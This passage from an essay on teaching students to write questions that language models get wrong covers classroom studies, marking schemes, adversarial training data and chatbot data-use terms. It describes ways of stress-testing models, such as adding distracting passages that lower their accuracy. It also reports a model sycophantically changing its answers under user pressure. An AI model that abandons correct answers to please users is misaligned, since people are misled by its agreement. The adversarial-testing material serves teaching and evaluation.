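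Instructions alone seemed good enough for one small classroom exercise. *Godfrey the GPT*, from New York University's School of Professional Studies, describes a precalculus course held there in autumn 2024. Students taught a customised version of ChatGPT that played a classmate confused about inverse functions. They might start by helping Godfrey find the inverse of f(x) = 3x + 2, which is (x − 2)/3, then explain what an inverse means when the numbers stand for costs and units sold.

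The instructors needed many rounds of revision to stop Godfrey from answering too quickly and correctly. In a survey, 90% of students reported feeling more engaged when they had to explain ideas, and 75% agreed that explaining helped them find gaps in their own understanding. The pilot had no comparison group and did not test what students had learned, so it shows that they liked the exercise and found it useful, but not that it improved their learning.

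### Breaking code that was correct

A teacher can alter a model's output instead of trying to keep the model ignorant. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues did this with 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland (*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, 2026).

Each student described a task to GPT-4o mini in ordinary language, and the model wrote a program. The software ran the program on hidden tests and, if it failed, gave it to the student unchanged. If the program passed, the software asked the same model for five versions with realistic bugs and gave the student the first one that still ran but failed the tests.

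One task was to count the negative numbers in a list. A typical planted bug made the program add 2 to the count for every negative number instead of 1, so a list with two negative numbers gave the answer 4. The student could correct the code by hand or write a new prompt. But a new prompt that led to a correct program usually triggered another bug, so most students had to read and repair the code themselves.

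Because the altered program has failed the tests, the failure is genuine as long as the tests are right. Students who hunt for real failures lack that assurance. The design would also work with a much stronger model, since the gap doesn't depend on what the model can do.

The software sometimes failed to plant a bug. On the counting task, students received correct code 15% of the time. If that rate held on every attempt, a student who asked for five versions would have a 56% chance of getting at least one correct program. On the hardest task, binary addition, students received correct code less than 1% of the time.

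When the first program in a session contained a planted bug, 68% of students edited the code before doing anything else, compared with 45% when the model had made the error itself. They solved the problem at that step 90% of the time with planted bugs and 51% of the time with the model's own errors. The median edit changed 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for the model's own errors.

Pădurean and colleagues don't treat this as evidence that planted bugs teach better. The software planted bugs only in otherwise correct programs, so those bugs were easier to repair. Natural errors more often came from a misunderstanding of the task, and students dealt with them by rewriting their descriptions. Together, the two kinds of error gave students practice in specifying programs and checking them.

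Almost all of the students (98%) solved the two problems they needed for credit, and about half agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix. Many wrote afterwards that they had practised debugging and reading code. The study had no control group, and it didn't test whether students became better at either. With 917 participants, it is by far the largest classroom study of a deliberate gap described here, but its size strengthens only the findings about what students did.

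### What a stronger test would require

A trial of a different use of AI shows what better evidence would look like. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI aids such as tutors, practice tools and simulated business meetings. The researchers grouped similar classes and randomly chose which would use the aids immediately and which would wait a term. They compared each class's results with its results from earlier years, and counted only supervised, in-person exams.

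Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). The aids weren't deliberate gaps, so this result isn't evidence of whether Socrates or the HES-SO exercise works. But the design dealt with the main weaknesses of both studies. Random assignment prevented keener students from choosing the treatment, classes without the aids ran during the same period, and nobody could use a chatbot in the exam. Li and colleagues had also preregistered their plans, although they decided only later to exclude classes whose exams allowed AI.

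The HES-SO exercise lasted a week, and its gain of 0.72 points is about 0.85 standard deviations of the second midterm grades. That is more than twice the effect Li and colleagues reported. They also cite an analysis in which active teaching methods improved results in university science courses by an average of 0.47 standard deviations. Given these smaller effects, a larger study of the HES-SO exercise would probably find a smaller gain.

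A single department could run a reasonable test. Half of the students, chosen at random, would teach a model about one topic while the other half did ordinary problems that took the same amount of time. The groups would swap for the next topic, so everyone had the same opportunities. A supervised exam would cover both topics, and the marker wouldn't know who had done what.

Without the swap, a trial would need roughly 150 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.32 standard deviations. A trial that split a class of 75 in half could reliably detect only effects of about 0.65 or more. Comparing each student's results on the two topics would reduce the number of students needed, but most courses would still have to combine several semesters or join with other courses.

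## What the student's explanation is for

A question that a model gets wrong is weak evidence that the student who wrote it understands the course. The student may have been lucky, since anyone who tries enough questions will eventually find one that even a reliable model gets wrong. The question may also be obscure. By asking for a number from the appendix of an old report, a student can produce a clear question with a correct answer key that the model really does fail, without having learned anything.

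Some tricks don't take much understanding either. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. The passages typically added only 37 words and didn't change the right answers, but average accuracy fell from about 59% to 46% with them, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. A student could try the same thing by adding a distracting paragraph to a textbook problem and copying the answer from the back of the book.

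### Four things an explanation can show

In the argon example, a student's explanation could show four different things:

- why the key is right
- where the model's reasoning breaks
- why the error was to be expected
- what would correct it

The student could show that the key is right by supposing that the argon doubles the volume. The partial pressure of each reacting gas (its share of the total pressure) then halves. At equilibrium, the ratio p(NH₃)² / (p(N₂) × p(H₂)³) has a fixed value at a given temperature. Halving every pressure divides the top by 4 and the bottom by 16, so the ratio becomes four times too large. It can return to its fixed value only if some ammonia turns back into nitrogen and hydrogen.

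The error in the model's reasoning is the step from argon being inert to nothing changing. Argon is inert, but the piston can move. A student who writes that the model "was wrong about argon" has not identified that error.

Finding the error in a model's reasoning takes some care, because a wrong answer often follows logically from the steps before it. When Akimitsu asked the models to explain their answers, the irrelevant passages cut their accuracy from 62% to 49%, but the share of answers that followed from the written reasoning barely changed (86% and 85%). The student therefore has to check each step as well as the conclusion. A right answer can also come with bad reasoning. *From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026) reports this from the George Mason midterm, where teams scored answers and explanations separately.

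The error was predictable if textbooks usually discuss inert gases in rigid vessels, where adding argon changes nothing. A student who points this out knows both the rule and its limits.

The best correction is the smallest hint that leads the model to the right answer. "The gases now fill a larger volume" leaves the model to work out the shift, while "the equilibrium moves towards nitrogen and hydrogen" states it. The student should also try an irrelevant hint, because the models that Do and colleagues tested often corrected themselves after irrelevant advice.

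### The error is known, but its cause is a guess

Once someone has checked the answer key, the student knows that the model's answer is wrong. The student still doesn't know why the model produced it, because chatting with a model doesn't reveal its internal workings. The textbook rule for rigid vessels could explain the argon answer, but so could a failure to account for the words "freely moving piston". Asking the model why it went wrong doesn't determine the cause, because the reply is more generated text, which may sound convincing without describing what actually happened.

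The student can still test a guess without looking inside the model. In a new conversation, the student can ask what happens to the volume when someone adds the argon. If the model answers that it increases, the model can use the information about the piston. The student can also rewrite the question so that no argon is added and someone pulls the piston up until the volume doubles. If the model also gets this right, it can handle expansion, and it probably has trouble connecting expansion with the argon.

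These tests use the same logic as Akimitsu's experiment, which changed one part of a problem and compared the results. That experiment had 45,402 graded responses and showed that irrelevant passages lower accuracy, but it did not show what happens inside the models. A student with ten or fifteen runs should claim even less. "The answer treats the vessel as rigid, and I suspect this is because textbooks usually do" is a good sentence for an assignment, while "The model memorised the wrong rule" claims more than the runs can support.

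### Whether explaining helps students learn

An explanation gives the marker something to assess, and writing it may also help the student. The nearest well-studied activity is self-explanation, in which learners explain new material to themselves, for example by working out why each step of a solution follows. In a typical experiment, only some students get prompts to explain while they study, and then everyone takes the same test.

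A meta-analysis pooled the results of 69 such comparisons, involving 5,917 learners. The average effect was 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 71st percentile. The table shows that average and some of the detailed results from Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers.

| Group of studies | Average effect | Number of comparisons |
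|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 69 |
| Undergraduates | 0.61 | 42 |
| Other group received no extra explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| Other group received a ready-made explanation | 0.35 | 6 |
| Learners explained what a concept means | 0.87 | 13 |
| Learners justified their own choice | 0.42 | 20 |
| Learners justified someone else's choice | 0.43 | 8 |
| Learners explained their own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |

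Working out why a model chose a wrong answer is closest to justifying someone else's choice, while showing why the keyed answer is right often means explaining a concept. The weakest result, 0.19, comes from only three comparisons and could easily be chance. It is still a reason to ask students about the subject matter, such as argon and pistons, before asking what the assignment taught them about their own thinking.

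Explaining also takes time that students could spend on other work. The average effect of explaining was 0.72 where the explainers took longer than the other group and 0.41 where both took about the same time. The difference may be due to chance, because only five comparisons had similar times, but 0.41 is the fairer figure for a teacher choosing between this exercise and another problem set.

The benefit may also fade. In experiments on mathematics, prompts to explain improved conceptual knowledge by 0.33 standard deviations immediately afterwards, but a week to a month later the effect was −0.05, which is effectively zero. The gain in students' ability to adapt a method to new problems lasted better (0.46 at first and 0.32 later). Few of these experiments took place in ordinary classes.

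Explaining a wrong answer as if it were right is less useful than explaining a correct one. In one experiment, five-year-olds who explained their own, often mistaken, solutions learned no more than children who explained nothing, while those who explained correct solutions did much better. In other studies, learners gained more when they also explained why a known mistake was wrong. Adversarial question writing suits this kind of explanation well, but a student whose answer key is wrong practises defending a misconception, so the key needs checking before the student writes the full explanation.

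Research on student-written questions is also encouraging. Rosenshine, Meister and Chapman (1996), in *Teaching Students to Generate Questions*, reviewed experiments in which students learned to write questions about what they read. Their comprehension of new texts improved by a median of 0.36 standard deviations on standardized tests and 0.86 on the experimenters' own tests. The lower figure is probably the better guide, since the experimenters' tests may match their teaching more closely. This evidence is less directly relevant because the students were practising reading rather than trying to write questions that were hard for a machine.

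The evidence from universities is mostly correlational. Across four studies of students in medicine and related subjects, those who wrote more multiple-choice questions for their classmates did slightly better in exams, with a correlation of 0.21. The correlation for answering classmates' questions was 0.22. Keen students probably do more of both, so the figures don't show how much either activity helps. The results for writing also varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.27 to 0.61.

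None of this research tested adversarial questions for language models. The self-explanation meta-analysis excluded studies in which learners explained material to another person, but here students write for a marker. A chatbot can also now write the explanation for them. Students who write their own explanations seem likely to benefit modestly, with an effect size probably nearer 0.4 than 0.6 compared with an equally long alternative task.

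### Three ways to ask for an explanation

Students can also do this kind of work without stumping a model. In *From Human Days to Machine Seconds*, a 2023 paper from MIT and other universities, Drori, Zhang and colleagues proposed exam "meta-questions" that give students a question and a model's answer. Students decide whether the answer is correct. If it is, they explain why, and if it isn't, they write the correct answer and explain that.

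One of the paper's examples of machine-written material would make a good meta-question. The task is to program bagging, a method that trains several models on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. When the models predict categories, the program should return the majority vote. The machine-written code instead finds the position of the largest number. If three models vote 0, 0 and 1, the majority vote is 0, but the code finds the third position, where the 1 is. A student who only recognised the general structure of a bagging program could easily accept the code.

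The explanation matters because guessing is easy. A student who tosses a coin will judge about half of the answers correctly, and one who always writes "correct" will do better if the teacher uses a strong model's answers without selecting among them. Judging answers has one large advantage over writing adversarial questions, which is that a correct answer from the model is as useful to the teacher as a wrong one. Drori and colleagues reported no results from students who had taken such an exam.

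*The gap between facts and understanding* (Burzlaff, 2026) describes a Cornell seminar on video testimony by Holocaust survivors. Students watch an interview, then give its transcript to an AI tool and write about where the tool's interpretation differs from their own. They have to explain how they know the tool missed something. Burzlaff had already seen ChatGPT leave out vital details when summarising survivors' experiences, according to the publisher's release *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*.

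An AI tool described one survivor's tone as flat and detached. A student disagreed, citing hand gestures and facial expressions in the video. The cause of this discrepancy is fairly clear, because the tool had only the words. The cause is less clear in another case, where the AI interpreted a survivor's reunion with her brother in Auschwitz as a comfort. A student knew from the video that the survivor had seen him on his way to the gas chambers. If the survivor said so aloud, the tool probably had this fact in the transcript and misread it. The student could check by searching the transcript.

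Burzlaff lets students see what the tool does well before they study its failures. In one early exercise, the tool detected that a survivor kept repeating "no question about it" at moments of intense recall. By the middle of the semester, Burzlaff reports, students had moved from asking whether they could use AI to asking what it missed. The report is a teacher's account of a single course, with no comparison group.

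At the University of Queensland, students argue against an AI tool on questions that have no answer key. In *The best way to teach students to think about AI?*, Bidar (2026) explains that students in business information systems first defend an assigned position in a live debate, for example on whether AI will eliminate technical data skills. They then ask the tool for a counterargument and evaluate it in writing, using evidence and concepts from the course.

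Students may reject every point the AI makes to protect a position they have just defended in public. Bidar's marking discourages this by requiring students who want the highest marks to retrace how they reached their judgement, concede the AI's good points, and say why those points did or didn't change their minds. Bidar believes, based on the students' reflections and work, that they became better at argument and at judging AI, but doesn't report a controlled test.

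### A marking scheme

A teacher who wants to reward understanding can put all of the marks on the question and the explanation. Here is an invented scheme worth 20 points:

| Part | Points | If the model was wrong | If the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3 | It is clear, has one right answer and needs knowledge from the course | The same |
| Key | 6 | The reasons would convince a classmate | The same |
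| Model's reasoning | 4 | The student finds the first false or unsupported step | The student names the step they expected to fail and shows how the model handled it |
| Cause | 4 | The student offers a guess, labels it as one and tests it | The student explains what the model's success implies about the original guess |
| Correction | 3 | The student finds a small hint that works and compares it with an irrelevant one | The student revises the question and gives a reason for the change |

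The answer key is worth the most points because the other parts depend on it. If the key is wrong, there was no error to explain, so the student also loses the points for the model's reasoning, the cause and the correction. A student who discovers the mistake before the deadline can use the last column instead.

Suppose a student in an economics course submits this question:

> At a monthly rent of P dollars, tenants want 2,000 − P flats and landlords offer P − 400. The law caps rent at $1,300. A new university then opens, and tenants want 300 more flats at every rent. How many flats do tenants now rent?

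The student's key is 900. Before the university opens, supply and demand meet at a rent of $1,200, so the $1,300 cap has no effect. Afterwards they would meet at $1,350, which is above the cap. At $1,300, tenants want 1,000 flats but landlords offer 900.

The model answers 950 in four of five runs. The student points out that the model correctly found that the cap had no effect at the old rent, then calculated a new rent of $1,350 without checking the cap again. The student suspects that the first check misled the model, and tests this by removing the old demand from the question. The model then answers correctly in all five runs. It also answers the original question correctly when given the hint "compare the cap with the new rent", while an irrelevant hint about landlords' costs makes no difference.

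This work earns 19 points. The student loses one point on the cause because removing the old demand also made the question shorter and simpler, which could explain the improvement.

A second student asks how many flats had controlled rents according to a town's 1987 housing report. The answer key, 4,112, is correct, and the model gives a different number every time. The student's explanation reads: "The report says 4,112. AI only predicts words and doesn't understand housing. It needs better training."

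| Part | Points available | Rent cap question | Housing report question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Key | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Model's reasoning | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cause | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Correction | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **19** | **3** |
| **Total if only stumping the model counts** | **20** | **20** | **20** |

The second student's remark about AI would fit any error on any subject, so it explains nothing about this one. The student would have done better to give the model the relevant page of the report. If the model then answered correctly, and an unrelated page didn't help, the student would have had good evidence that the model failed only because it lacked the document. That could have raised the total to 10, but no higher, because looking up a number doesn't require economics.

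### When the student faces a stronger model

If students are marked on getting a wrong answer from a model, their marks depend heavily on which model they use. On Akimitsu's problems without the irrelevant passages, the weakest model was right 27% of the time and the strongest 83%. If each student wrote five questions of similar difficulty, nearly all would get at least one wrong answer from the weakest model, compared with about 60% from the strongest. Only about 10% would get one from a model that was right 98% of the time.

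Students would also have a reason to look for the weakest model. A teacher can prevent this by naming one model for everyone to use, but luck would still matter, and next year's students might have to work against a much stronger model to earn the same marks.

Researchers who paid people to write adversarial examples faced a similar problem. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers read a passage and wrote statements that were definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, trying to make a model choose the wrong label. They could stop after five unsuccessful tries in the first round and ten in later ones. The researchers paid a bonus only when other people confirmed that the model was wrong, and raised payments as the rounds became harder. A teacher can copy the limit on tries and the independent check, but can't keep raising marks as models improve.

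The marking scheme deals with this by allowing full marks for a well-documented failed attempt. Suppose the economics student faces a stronger model, which answers 900 in every run. The student shows that the model compared the cap with the new rent, the step they expected it to miss, and concludes that their guess was wrong for this model. They then revise the question so that a later fall in demand makes the cap irrelevant again, and explain why a second change might be harder to follow. This work could earn 19 or 20 points, but it would earn none if only stumping the model counted.

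A student might try to exploit this by submitting an ordinary textbook exercise and reporting that the model solved it. That could earn up to 9 points for the question and the answer key, but little for the rest unless the student had a plausible reason to expect an error. The student should write down that reason before giving the model the question, because it is easy to invent one afterwards.

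The marker also needs a record of every attempt, including failed ones. In a related assignment where students grade a model's answers, Fordham University's *AI Ready* asks them to submit their exact prompts, the full responses and their evaluations. It also suggests collecting links to the conversations so the teacher can verify the prompts.

Giving no credit for success might make the exercise less exciting, and some students may give up once they know that a failed attempt is enough. A teacher could add one bonus point when a classmate confirms that the model answered wrongly. Success would still be rewarded, but luck and the choice of model could change the mark by only 5%.

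## Whether the model learns anything

In the rent example, a hint led the model to the right answer, but the next student will face the same model, because correcting a model in conversation doesn't change its weights. "Teaching a model" can also mean supplying data that its developer later uses in training, which does change the weights, or adding to a benchmark that developers try to do well on. A benchmark doesn't change a model by itself, but it may influence what developers train their next model to do.

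### Three routes for one question

Suppose the chemistry student tells the model that the piston rises when argon enters the cylinder, and the model then gives the right answer. A chatbot's software sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new message, so the correction is now in the model's input. A classmate who asks the same question in a new conversation will probably get the original wrong answer. Some chatbots save notes about a user and add them to that user's later conversations, which might help the student who made the correction but nobody else.

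The model's agreement may not even show that the correction was good, since models often correct themselves after irrelevant advice too. Shehu and colleagues report that at least one team at George Mason noticed a model changing its answers under pressure from the user, and called this sycophancy. The chemistry student could test for this by starting a new conversation and giving the model a false correction, such as the claim that the argon pushes the equilibrium towards ammonia.

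The question can affect the model's weights only if the developer has permission to train on the conversation, selects it from a huge number of others and turns it into a training example. The developer usually lacks that permission if the student used a university account. A conversation from a consumer account may be used, but the student has no way to find out. The developer also has to work out whether the student or the model was right, because the conversation would look much the same if the student had insisted on a wrong answer key.

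A student's question reaches a benchmark only if someone collects it, checks the answer key and shares it with people who test models. In most courses nobody does this, and the question goes no further than the marker. Shehu and colleagues printed the George Mason students' prompts in their paper's appendix, but left the release of a dataset with the chatbots' responses for the future. The 80 student tasks in AcademiClaw did become a benchmark. Developers can use such a benchmark to find a model's weaknesses, or they can train on the published questions, which may raise the score without making the model any better at similar problems.

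### Early experiments on adversarial training data

Even if a developer trained a model on a class's questions, the model might not improve much. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* with 984 paid online workers, 741 of whom wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. Two groups tried to fool a model, one BERT and the other ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model to fool.

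The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions of each type. The table shows how often one model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the expected answer after training on questions from the BERT group or on ordinary ones. "All attempts" is a random sample that includes questions BERT answered correctly.

| Test questions | Trained on successful adversarial questions | Trained on all attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
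|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, written against the strongest model | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP, also adversarial | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| Trivia | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| News articles | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| Biomedicine | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |

Training on adversarial questions improved the model's results on other adversarial questions and usually worsened them elsewhere. The failed attempts were also useful, since training on a mix of failed and successful attempts gave better results than training on the successes alone on four of these five tests.

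One likely reason is that writers rewarded for fooling a model keep returning to its weak spots. In sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", as did 103 of all attempts to fool the model and 50 of the successful ones. Wrong answer keys may be another reason, because they make a question more likely to count as a success, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

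Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon, so they ran theirs for 20 rounds (*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, 2021). Workers wrote statements about ten passages from old books, and a model had to decide whether each statement followed from its passage. One group wrote without a model, another against a model that never changed, and a third against a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything that group had written so far.

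Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers. The researchers tested the resulting models on roughly 1,000 statements that experts had written without trying to fool any model. After the first four rounds, the ordinary statements had produced the most accurate model. After 20 rounds, the statements written against the constantly retrained model led to 26% fewer errors than the ordinary ones.

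These results don't really contradict Kaushik and colleagues, who collected a single round and tested on unfamiliar material. Wallace and colleagues collected about 1,100 statements per passage from each group and tested on the same ten passages. A class that writes one batch of questions against a chatbot is much closer to the first few rounds, when ordinary data worked better. Both studies also used models far smaller than today's, so their results are a poor guide to how a current model would respond.

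### When models write the questions

Developers need new problems. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck (2026)* argues that the supply of training tasks limits progress in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. But developers can also have models write the problems.

R-Zero, a system from 2025, uses two copies of a model. One copy, the challenger, writes a question, and the other, the solver, answers it several times. The solver's most common answer then serves as the key. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, give the challenger's reward, leaving aside a penalty for repetition, as

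Reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the share of attempts that match the key. A question that divides the solver's attempts evenly earns 1, one with 90% agreement earns 0.2, and one that always gets the same answer earns nothing.

Suppose the solver wrongly answers "nothing changes" to the argon question in seven of ten attempts. The majority vote makes that answer the key, and training then reinforces the mistake. If the solver makes the mistake in all ten attempts, the system discards the question as too easy. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback (2026)* points out that keys chosen by majority vote become less reliable as questions get harder. A student's checked key would correct such mistakes, which R-Zero can't do by itself.

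R-Zero also tends to accumulate bad questions. *Questioning the Questions (2026)* sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge them. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. R-Zero keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree, which made the problem worse, presumably because unclear questions also divide the answers. A class that keeps only questions the model appears to get wrong has the same problem. Repairing R-Zero's questions raised a small model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 46.54 to 49.91.

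Yu and colleagues' version shows the challenger up to five human-written questions with answers each time, and trains the solver on both human-written and machine-written questions. The human examples come from a collection of 232,000 gathered from the web.

| Training of an 8-billion-parameter model | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 53.7 |
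| 1% of the human collection | 55.1 |
| 5% of the human collection | 56.7 |
| A comparison model trained on the full collection | 56.0 |

A small amount of human material therefore helped a lot, but even 1% of the collection is about 2,300 examples, far more than one class would write. These were also ordinary questions, not ones written to defeat a model. People may not have to write questions at all. SPICE, a system that draws questions and answers from a large set of documents, scored 55.4 with the same model. With a smaller model, it scored 51.4, slightly above the 50.7 that Yu and colleagues got from 5% of the human examples. Training on questions drawn from a chemistry textbook might therefore give much of the benefit of training on a class's questions.

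### Adversarial questions about contracts

*Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (Grari, Tomoiagă et al., 2025) automates a task very close to the student's assignment. The system gives a contract to a strong model and a weak one and asks both the same question. The strong model compares the two answers and rewrites the question to expose the weak model's misunderstanding more clearly. After several rounds, the researchers train the weak model on the final questions and the strong model's answers.

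A question might start by asking for the definition of a legal term, which the weak model can copy from the contract. A harder one might ask whether an insurance policy covers a client who has an accident while hiking abroad, so that the model has to combine several clauses.

The test used 491 questions about three commercial contracts. Training on the adversarial questions raised the score of the weak model, Llama 3 8B, from 69.5% to 82.7%. The score was 75.8% when the strong model wrote challenging questions without seeing the weak model's answers. The adversarial questions also required less training text, about 96,000 tokens (pieces of words) compared with 147,000. Targeting a particular model's weaknesses helped here, at least for one small model and three documents.

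The method depends on a stronger model that can already answer the questions correctly. It can transfer knowledge to a weaker model, but it can't reveal a mistake that both models make. A student who finds and proves such a mistake in a leading model has produced something the method couldn't have. *J-Zero (2026)* uses a third model to score the answers and trains that judge too, but if the judge makes the same mistake about argon, it will give the wrong answer full marks.

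### What student questions could add

Human data is expensive relative to its benefit. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares what the same budget buys when people or models choose the better of two answers. It puts the cost at about $1.30 per human example and one or two cents per synthetic one. For general helpfulness, a developer with $400 could therefore buy 307 human examples or about 39,000 synthetic ones.

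At every budget where they tested both, up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarizing text. Mixing the two generally didn't help, which seems to conflict with the results of Yu and colleagues. But Yu and colleagues also used human examples to guide the writing of new questions, which may be a better use of a small collection than adding it to a large training set.

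Human-written data does better when the comparison uses equal numbers of examples. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers (2026)* trained models to classify text in several languages. Up to about 100 examples, human and synthetic data worked about equally well. Beyond that, adding human data kept helping, while the benefit of adding synthetic data levelled off. With 400 examples, the gap reached 10% in some languages. Human writing is also more varied. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets (2025)* gives human-written data a score of 89 and synthetic data 80 on one measure of diversity.

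None of these experiments used student questions, so they can only suggest what a class might contribute. A class of 30 writing five questions each would produce 150, about the range where human examples had no clear advantage. The developer might get the questions for free but would still have to pay to check them, and in the Maryland competition only 38% of the questions in college students' sets were acceptable. Student questions seem most likely to be worth the effort when leading models get them wrong and their answers are proven correct, or when they include facts that aren't online.

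### Where the explanation goes

The student's explanation could be used in training in three ways. It could serve as a worked solution, and training would make each successive word of the partial-pressure calculation more likely, so that the model learns to imitate it. It could serve as a correction, and training would pair the student's answer with the model's original one and make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Or it could be turned into a scoring rubric, which is a list of points such as "notices that the volume increases". Another model would score many attempts against the list, and training would reinforce the best.

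*D²Evo (2026)* trains a model to write new, moderately hard problems by giving it a real problem of medium difficulty and its worked solution. A student's explanation could likewise help produce a family of questions about gases in vessels with moving walls.

But developers often don't need the explanation. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* describes reinforcement learning with checkable answers as the dominant way to train models to reason. In this method the reward depends on the final answer, so training would use only "towards nitrogen and hydrogen" from the student's three paragraphs about partial pressures.

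Some evidence suggests that judging the steps adds to this. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps of a model's mathematical solutions as right or wrong. The researchers trained one grading model on these labels and another only on whether the final answer was correct. Each grader then picked the most promising of many attempted solutions. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The one trained on final answers did so for 72.4%, despite having far more training examples.

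The marking scheme also requires students to find the first false step, so this is the part of their work that most resembles useful training data. But Lightman and colleagues used about 800,000 step labels, and labels are much simpler than written explanations. A developer looking at a single student question would probably find the explanation most useful for checking the answer key.

### Which conversations developers may train on

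Most major chatbots use consumers' conversations for training by default, according to Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. University accounts usually have different terms. The table summarizes what three companies have published.

| Account | Training on conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Allowed unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Edu | Off by default |
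| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Allowed unless the user turns it off |
| Claude for Education | Not covered by the consumer terms |
| Gemini with a Google education account | Not allowed |

The ChatGPT rows come from OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, and the Gemini row from Google's *The Gemini app is now available to all education users* (2025). The Claude rows reflect a change in 2025. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) reports that Anthropic had previously trained on conversations only if users switched this on. Anthropic also extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who allow training (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025).

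Students who write adversarial questions should be especially careful with the feedback buttons. A thumbs down is a natural response to a wrong answer, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may use the entire conversation for training if a user gives feedback, even if that user has opted out. Opting out also applies only to new conversations, so students need to do it before they start. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat is another option, but it doesn't keep the conversation in the user's history, so students have to save a copy for the marker.

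Students who want their corrections to reach the developer can allow training and press the button, as long as they aren't sharing anyone else's work.

### Copyright, privacy and consent

Students usually own the copyright in coursework they write, though national laws and university rules differ. But copyright protects only the wording of the argon question, not the idea of putting argon under a piston, so anyone can write a new question using that idea. Students also typically give a chatbot's company permission to use what they type when they accept its terms.

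Students also may not own everything they paste into an AI tool. The economics student might upload a page from a textbook, and the Cornell students uploaded transcripts of Holocaust survivors' testimony. The author or archive may object even if the student doesn't.

A question about argon contains no personal information, but a chatbot account does, so a teacher who requires students to use consumer chatbots is also requiring them to give companies personal data. Wheeler notes, for example, that Claude's 2025 policy added device location to the data collected automatically. The US law FERPA restricts how universities disclose students' education records. European data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data, and where that basis is consent, people must be able to refuse freely, which is difficult for students when the person asking also grades them. University accounts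 make compliance easier, but a teacher should still ask the university which tools it has approved.

George Mason and HES-SO, the Swiss university, handled this very differently. The George Mason students used free consumer chatbots in October 2025, so the companies' consumer terms applied to their conversations. Shehu asked for their consent to be named as co-authors separately from the grading, told them that refusing wouldn't affect their marks, and explained that their names would stay online. It would have been better for a colleague with no role in the grading to ask. The paper lists 36 of the 40 students, which gave them public credit for their work. But agreeing to be a co-author doesn't mean agreeing to let a chatbot company train on one's conversations.

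Kucharavy and colleagues ran an open model on HES-SO's own server and didn't log the conversations. No developer could train on them, and the students didn't need accounts with a chatbot company. But the researchers could see only the screenshots students chose to send, so they couldn't study how students searched for the gap or check an unsuccessful student's attempts. A teacher who needs that evidence could log conversations locally, tell students in advance, and delete the logs after the marks are final.

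### Whether this is unpaid work

Companies and researchers pay people to write questions that models get wrong, while students do it for marks and often pay tuition. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.75 for five questions, which was meant to come to about $15 an hour, plus $0.15 for each one the model got wrong. The project cost about $50,000.

Specialists could earn much more. Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. About 13,000 submissions stumped the models, so the prize money averaged about $38 per successful submission. If a class of 30 wrote 150 questions that all fooled the model, they would be worth $45 at the crowdworkers' rate and about $5,800 at the specialists' average. The specialists' figure is surely too high for most coursework, but a student who found an important failure in a leading model might reasonably expect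 some of the credit.

The usual reply is that students benefit most, because they write the questions in order to learn. Kucharavy and colleagues argue this for their own exercise, where the students received bonus points and expected to learn more, and nobody could profit from their conversations. The argument is weaker when a company receives the work, especially since there is still limited evidence that these exercises improve learning. Work that is worthwhile for students can also benefit a company.

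Most teachers can avoid the dispute by using an account or a local model that doesn't supply training data. Students learn just as much this way. If a teacher wants to publish a benchmark or send the questions to a developer, students should be able to say no and still get the same marks. Those who agree should receive credit and a share of any payment.

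## How students can have AI do the assignment

Students can have AI write their questions, even though a question that the target model can answer doesn't count as a success. That rule seems to make cheating hard, and Yang and colleagues rely on the same idea when they set problems that a model can't solve without a student's guidance. But a student can ask a different model to write the question, or ask the target model for fifty and keep one that works. If a well-documented failed attempt can earn full marks, the question doesn't have to stump the model.

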